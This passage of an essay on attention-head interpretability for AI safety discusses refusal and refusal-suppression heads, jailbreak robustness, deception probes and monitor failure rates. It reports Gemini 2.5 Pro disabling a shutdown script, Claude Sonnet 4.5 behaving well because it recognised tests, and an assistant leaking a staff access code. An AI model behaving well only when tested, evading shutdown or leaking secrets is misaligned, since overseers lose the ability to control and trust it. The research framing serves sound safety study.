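The effect of ablating a head also depends on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues left system prompts out of their main tests because they had found that instructions and examples in the prompt could make even base models refuse nearly every harmful request. When they used Llama-2's official format with a short system prompt, ablating the safety head raised the share of harmful responses from zero to just over 30%, about half the level in the main test. A system prompt can itself make the model refuse, so it can hide the effect of losing a head.

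Self-repair could have the same result. Srivastava and Panda suggest that other components compensated for the missing heads, but they inferred this from the lack of change and did not measure it. They could have measured it by ablating the heads while holding later components at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup name movers. If refusals then became less likely, compensation would be a good explanation, but if nothing changed, the heads probably weren't important to begin with.

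Counting reversed refusals, like checking only a model's top answer, can miss a drop in the probability of refusing. The studies also used different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between Llama-2 and its successors.

### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads seem to make refusal less likely. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's final-layer activations whether it would refuse. With 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers, the probe was right more than 95% of the time on examples not used in training. They then applied it at every token of the model's reasoning.

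In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff and interpret it as a sign that these models recognise a harmful request but something later suppresses the refusal.

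To find out what causes the cliff, the researchers applied the probe separately to each head's output at that point. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the predicted chance of refusal, and the researchers named these *refusal suppression heads*. This test measures only direct effects, so it would miss a head that causes the cliff through other heads.

In the next test, ablating 3% of the heads reduced harmful responses to below 10% on JailbreakBench and on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are designed to deceive the model. Without ablation, two of the models studied gave harmful responses to between 19% and 38% of these prompts. The paper is unclear about whether the 3% refers to all heads or only to those with a suppressing effect. These tests also used harmful prompts, so a model that refused every request would pass them. For the name to fit, the heads should have little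 effect on answers to harmless requests.

Yin and colleagues warn that ablation may damage other abilities and that self-repair limits its effect. As a defence, they propose extra training on the examples with the largest cliffs. Training on 700 such examples, selected from about 40,000, reduced harmful responses in two models to between 3% and 6%. Training on the full collection reduced them slightly further, to between 1% and 2.5%, but lowered scores on a difficult reasoning benchmark a little more.

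The selection uses the probe and doesn't need a list of heads, so it could work just as well if the refusal suppression heads were misnamed.

### Spreading safety over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, an attacker needs to interfere with only those few. Huang and colleagues found that the eight most important heads in Llama-2 together wrote less along the refusal direction on prompts designed to get round its refusals than on the plain requests. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes heads that attacks suppress from heads that keep responding to harmful content even when the attack succeeds. A monitor that reads the second kind might still detect an attack that the model fails to refuse.

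Huang and colleagues instead tried to make their models less dependent on any small group of heads. They trained each of the four models on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads. Because different heads were off each time, the model couldn't rely on the same few to produce a refusal. They also trained each model on its own answers to harmless instructions, with all the heads on, to preserve its other abilities.

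After the training, ablating the top-ranked heads increased harmful responses much more gradually. The models also resisted four automated attacks much better. The attacks had produced harmful responses 38% to 100% of the time before the training, but afterwards none succeeded more than 2% of the time in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, still gave harmful responses to 21% of prompts from one attack and 8% from another.

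On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal rates changed by less than 2.5 points, so the models hadn't just learned to refuse everything. Most scores on general benchmarks changed only slightly.

It is less certain that spreading safety over more heads caused the improvement, because the results compare each trained model with the original, which had no extra safety training. Training on the same 256 instructions without switching off heads might have provided some of the protection. A comparison with a model trained that way would show how much the spreading contributes.

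The experiment does show that a fairly small amount of training can change which heads refusal depends on while leaving most other behaviour alone. A list of safety heads may therefore be out of date after the next round of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this drift by excluding their safety circuit from later helpfulness training. The share of harmless responses to AdvBench requests fell from 95% to about 94%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 89.3%.

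### From refusal to truthfulness

A model can also decline to answer because it doesn't know. This kind of refusal is closer to honesty than to safety, though the wording may be almost the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds in three models. Most heads contributed little to either. Of the rest, some contributed to both and others mainly to one. MLPs in late layers also contributed, especially to the part specific to knowledge-based refusal.

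The study ablated heads that wrote strongly along the direction specific to knowledge refusals. This weakened the internal signal more than removing heads in general would, but that is partly to be expected, because the same direction was used to choose the heads and to measure the effect. A stronger test would check whether the model starts making up answers to questions it had previously declined. The shared heads are a practical problem for monitoring, because unusual activity in them could reflect either a refusal to share information or a lack of knowledge.

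Resisting attacks and telling the truth also seem to be largely separate. Huang and colleagues' training greatly changed the models' resistance to attack, but it changed their scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by less than half a point.

The best-known work on truthfulness at the level of heads is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) by Li, Patel and colleagues, who steered selected heads towards truthful answers while a model was writing. As with refusal, a successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally relies on those heads. The choice of questions also matters, because steering learned from questions about misconceptions might make a model more sceptical in general, which would help on those questions but hurt on ones where the popular answer is correct.

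Retrieval heads have a clearer job, which is to copy the relevant passage of a long prompt into the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) links them to factual accuracy for this reason. Copying makes the answer faithful to the document, including any errors in it. For example, if a contract in the prompt gives the wrong date, a retrieval head that works correctly will help the model repeat it.

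*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Guo and Ren, 2023) studied a model instructed to answer true-or-false questions dishonestly. These questions are nearly as convenient as IOI because they have short answers and a known right response. But the instruction to lie is in the prompt, so a head that matters for the lie may simply be attending to that instruction, which would be absent if a model deceived someone without being told to.

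## Arguments for and against using named circuits in safety claims

Researchers found most of the known safety heads in open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using short, direct requests. A developer who wants to use such a result to say something about a commercial assistant needs an argument that connects the two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. *Original role.* In the model that researchers studied, on the prompts they used, a head does a job that contributes to the behaviour.
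2. *Matching head.* The deployed model has a corresponding head.
3. *Same role here.* The corresponding head does that job in the situation of concern, such as a new jailbreak.
4. *No other route.* Nothing else in the deployed model produces the behaviour.

The conclusion is that the deployed model behaves as it does because of this head and would stop if the head did.

An argument can be weak even with fairly good evidence for every step. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. A developer who finds the head in the deployed model itself does not have to match it with a head in another model, but still has to show that it does the same job in the situation of concern and that the model has no other route to the same behavior.

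### What each use requires

| Use | Matching head | Same role here | No other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Worth checking | Worth checking | Not needed |
| Explaining an incident | Needed | Needed for that incident | Needed only if the head is supposed to be the whole cause |
| Editing a model to stop a behaviour | Needed | Needed wherever the edit has to work | Needed, including for routes that take over after the edit |
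| Monitoring, with activity as a warning | Needed | Needed on inputs nobody has seen yet | Not needed |
| Monitoring, with inactivity as reassurance | Needed | Needed on inputs nobody has seen yet | Needed |
| Claiming that a harmful mechanism is absent | Needed | Needed on every relevant input | Needed for every component and combination of components |

A published head is nearly always good enough to suggest a hypothesis, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only some research time. An edit can work even when the developer has misdescribed the head, because the developer can test the edited model directly. But editing a head, or using a monitor that treats its activity as a warning, also requires that the head do nothing else important, which isn't among the four premises.

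### A leaked access code

Suppose a company puts a staff access code in an assistant's system prompt, and the assistant writes the code out for a customer. An engineer who has read about induction heads says that these heads caused the leak.

The original role of induction heads has good support. When Feucht and colleagues ablated token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, the model lost its ability to copy nonsense, and an access code is much like nonsense text for a model. The engineer then runs the assistant on repeated random tokens and finds twelve heads with high prefix matching scores, so the deployed model has prefix-matching heads.

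To test whether the twelve induction heads do the same job here, she replays the conversation 100 times. The assistant writes the correct code in 80 runs. When she blocks those heads' attention to the code, it writes the correct code in 6 runs, compared with 79 when she blocks twelve random heads from the same layers. The induction heads evidently copy the code. But with them blocked, the assistant still begins its answer with "The access code is" in 78 runs, and then usually gets the code wrong. So something other than these heads makes the assistant answer when it should refuse.

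Disabling the heads would not protect the code, because the assistant can still produce it without them. When she asks for the code with a hyphen between the characters, the assistant gets it right in 35 of 100 runs even with the heads blocked.

She then rereads the system prompt, which contains an instruction to give staff the code on request but no way to recognise staff. She adds an instruction never to write the code out, and the assistant refuses in 99 of 100 runs. Her remark about induction heads correctly explained the copying, but the ambiguous instruction is a more useful explanation for preventing another leak.

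### The case for looking inside

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to think that safety would depend on examining models' internals. He explains why in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), though he now rejects that conclusion. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking the computation behind its words seems much harder. He cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example of the view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

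Experiments on attention heads, such as ablations, have the advantage of not relying on the model's own account of why it did something. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, a difference in their internals might be the only way to tell them apart.

Named circuits give safety claims less support than they first appear to, because most circuit experiments measure how the model's output changes on prompts that the researcher chose. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, ablating heads during the test will identify the heads that produce the good behaviour. To find the heads that matter in ordinary use, the researcher would also need prompts on which the model behaves as it ordinarily does.

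Named heads have a further advantage if their types recur across models. Induction and successor heads occur in several model families, and testing for them takes little compute, so a developer can check a new model for them without repeating the original research. An investigator can also start from a known circuit, as Nainani and colleagues did when they added the missing connections to the IOI circuit. These are good reasons to use named heads to suggest hypotheses, but they don't reduce the evidence needed to show that a head has the same role on a new jailbreak.

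### Complexity and rare cases

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, makes a much broader case against explaining models through their parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott think language models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if so short a description captured what the model does, something far simpler should be able to replace the model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, and the danger often comes from them.

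The argument from size counts against explaining a whole model. A named circuit is meant to explain only one behaviour, and a short description can do that fairly well. For example, the three-step IOI algorithm fits in a paragraph and correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors.

Rare cases are a more serious problem for named circuits. On those same prompts, the algorithm had no name left to output, yet GPT-2 small usually still gave "Mary" the higher probability. A jailbreak is a rare case that somebody has deliberately looked for, so it is likely to be one where a short description of a head's role no longer holds.

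Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", but several of their examples have little to do with attention heads. Feature visualisations and saliency maps were developed for image classifiers, and sparse autoencoders are used to find features, not heads. Their most relevant example is the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, which they say took months of intensive work and explained less once the format of the questions changed. This is fair criticism of the description of the heads, but less persuasive as evidence that the work achieved nothing, because the heads did account for most of the model's performance on the original questions.

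Some researchers recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They point out that removing whole layers often leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, which suggests that individual components reveal less than the way they are organised. A developer can read or change a direction in the residual stream without knowing which heads write to it, so the direction can be useful even if the heads' names are wrong.

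A direction found on some prompts can still fail on others. In the comments on Nanda's post, a reader asked him about a probe that reportedly detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. He replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

Even 99% accuracy may not be enough for a monitor. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe correctly classifies 99% of deceptive replies and 99% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A monitor based on named heads would have the same problem.

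### Retraining and updates

Bali and colleagues ask whether two teams who train the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads. They consider this stability a prerequisite for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that people can't check unaided. They found that attention patterns in the middle layers often differed between retrained models, which is a reason for concern.

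But a developer normally supervises one trained model with fixed weights. If a head in that model takes part in refusing requests, it doesn't matter for monitoring that a different head would have had this role after another training run. The developer does have to repeat the search for each new model, but instability is a decisive objection only if the developer relies on a published list of heads instead of searching.

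One of their examples involves a claim about biology. If researchers train a model on data about a disease and find a circuit in it, they shouldn't take the circuit as an account of the disease unless it recurs in retrained models. That is right for a claim about the disease, but a claim about why this particular model made a diagnosis could be true even if no other model worked that way.

Bali and colleagues also found that, in deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. A developer who monitored only the heads that reappear in every training run would therefore miss some of the most important ones.

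Updates to a deployed model raise a similar problem. A reader told Nanda that interpretations would quickly go out of date if models kept learning while in use. Nanda expected them to hold unless the updates used a sizeable fraction of the total training compute or the developer directly trained the model to defeat the interpretability technique. Claims about particular heads may be less durable, because Huang and colleagues needed little training to make refusal depend less on a few heads. But they trained the model for that purpose, so ordinary fine-tuning may have less effect. The cautious policy is to repeat the tests after every update, which is practical for a few heads.

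### Showing that nothing is there

Nanda thinks interpretability can't establish with high reliability that a harmful mechanism is absent. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about deception, but to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit, they would have to know that they hadn't missed one. Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90% of the model, 99%, or 99.99%.

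One reader suggested getting round this by running only the part of a model that researchers understood. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out whatever the remaining 0.1% contained. Another reader agreed in principle, but replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of the small parts they try to explain. That estimate seems too low for some heads, since copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of one head's direct effect, but even that is far from 99.9% of a whole model. Nanda disagreed with the proposal under the current meaning of "understand", because an apparent explanation can hide things nobody has understood. He said he might agree under a stricter definition, but would still worry that many rules that each made sense could have unexpected effects when combined. His main concern was whether the approach was practical.

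Another reply was that it might be enough to know whether deception is high and rising from one generation of models to the next, or low and falling. That would be much easier than proving there is no deception at all. But if the measurement relies on named heads, those heads have to do the same thing in successive models. Otherwise, a measured fall could just mean that the behaviour had moved to other heads.

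Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, lists self-repair among the reasons why a near-complete explanation of a model still seems far out of reach, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal experiments. If ablating every known deception head left the behaviour unchanged, the behaviour might be coming from another route that was already active or from one that compensated for the ablation. Researchers can separate these cases by holding later components at their normal outputs, but only for the components they think to hold.

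Nanda thinks that neither internal nor behavioural tests will be highly reliable against AI systems far more intelligent than people. He loosely defines high reliability as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He says his prediction about the tests is a forecast of how research will go, and that he isn't very confident in it. For now, he wants developers to combine interpretability with other imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

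The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how often both monitors miss the same dangerous replies. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same replies, the second monitor adds nothing. A monitor based on attention heads could therefore be useful alongside one that reads the model's written reasoning, even if it were no more accurate, as long as it caught some dangerous replies the other missed.

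### Methods that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used in 2025

Google DeepMind describes three investigations of commercial models, and none of them relied on a named attention head.

Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the most effective vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better.

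This result strongly supports intervening on a model's internals, since the behavioural tests alone had given the wrong impression. It gives weaker support for naming the parts, because the researchers knew very little about how the model detected tests. They also had to interpret the effect carefully, because several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the misaligned behaviour.

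Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. As with the leaked code, the useful explanation came from the prompt, and the researchers did not investigate further.

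A search of Gemini 3 Pro's training records for strange behaviour found some signs that the model knew it was being tested, which the model's safety report discusses briefly. The search examined what the model wrote, so it did not require identifying the attention heads involved.

Google DeepMind chose these cases to support its recommendation that researchers try simple methods first, so they aren't a survey of everything developers do. The recommendation still sets a sensible standard for named heads. Even when a head has a clear role, a developer should ask whether knowing that role lets them predict or change some behaviour better than they could with a prompt or a steering vector.

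The same document gives little weight to studies of GPT-2 small, because such small models are too different from leading ones. It also says the team no longer considers internal methods inherently more rigorous than behavioural ones. A reader who disagreed with the approach replied that the most important scientific breakthroughs are nearly impossible to plan by working backwards from their eventual uses. That is a good reason to keep studying circuits, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence about that model.

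### Auditing the claims

Some of these disagreements would be easier to settle if outsiders could see which evidence each claim depends on. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a task from abstract algebra. A third study found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made the two hard to compare, neither of which peer review had revealed.

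The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. The community would turn the lessons into short, revisable guidelines that professional auditors could adopt. The paper also proposes a record linking each claim to the assumptions and individual experiments behind it. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people who follow those claims.

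This last part would especially suit claims about named heads. The claim that a refusal monitor works might depend on a match between two models, and that match might depend on an attention test. If the developer retrained the model, the match would lapse, and everyone using the monitor could see that the monitor needed checking.

The proposal acknowledges that the platform has no active users yet and that auditing the largest models could require too much computation. It also warns against treating a completed checklist as proof. It responds to the objection that standards would discourage original work by saying that the guidelines should cover only minimum requirements. Biologists already have minimum reporting rules for one type of gene experiment, but similar rules may be harder to agree on in a field where researchers still disagree about what a circuit is.

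Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a smaller change that authors could make immediately. They recommend that authors who make a causal claim say so in the abstract and explain how the experiment supports that claim rather than another explanation. Authors should also list their assumptions, test at least one and say what would change if they failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch hasn't activated a dormant parallel circuit and that the circuit includes every causal route. The second assumption is close to the "no other route" premise.

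Lin and Liu selected ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. They judged that eight at least partly used a validation score, such as faithfulness, instead of stating the assumptions. They don't claim that the ten papers are representative. A second audit covered 30 papers but used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it couldn't show what the papers disclosed elsewhere. Its two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed.

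Their rating of the IOI paper also seems too harsh. They record no test that could have shown its claim to be false, although Wang and colleagues searched for removals that would break their circuit and published the ones they found. A paper can test an important assumption without a heading that says so, though a heading would help readers who want to use the result elsewhere find out what was tested.

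The engineer's disclosure about the leaked code could be short. She could report that the twelve heads copy the code when the assistant begins to state it, that blocking random heads had almost no effect, and that the model can still produce the code by another route when someone asks for it with hyphens. She would also state her assumption that blocking attention doesn't disturb anything else that matters.
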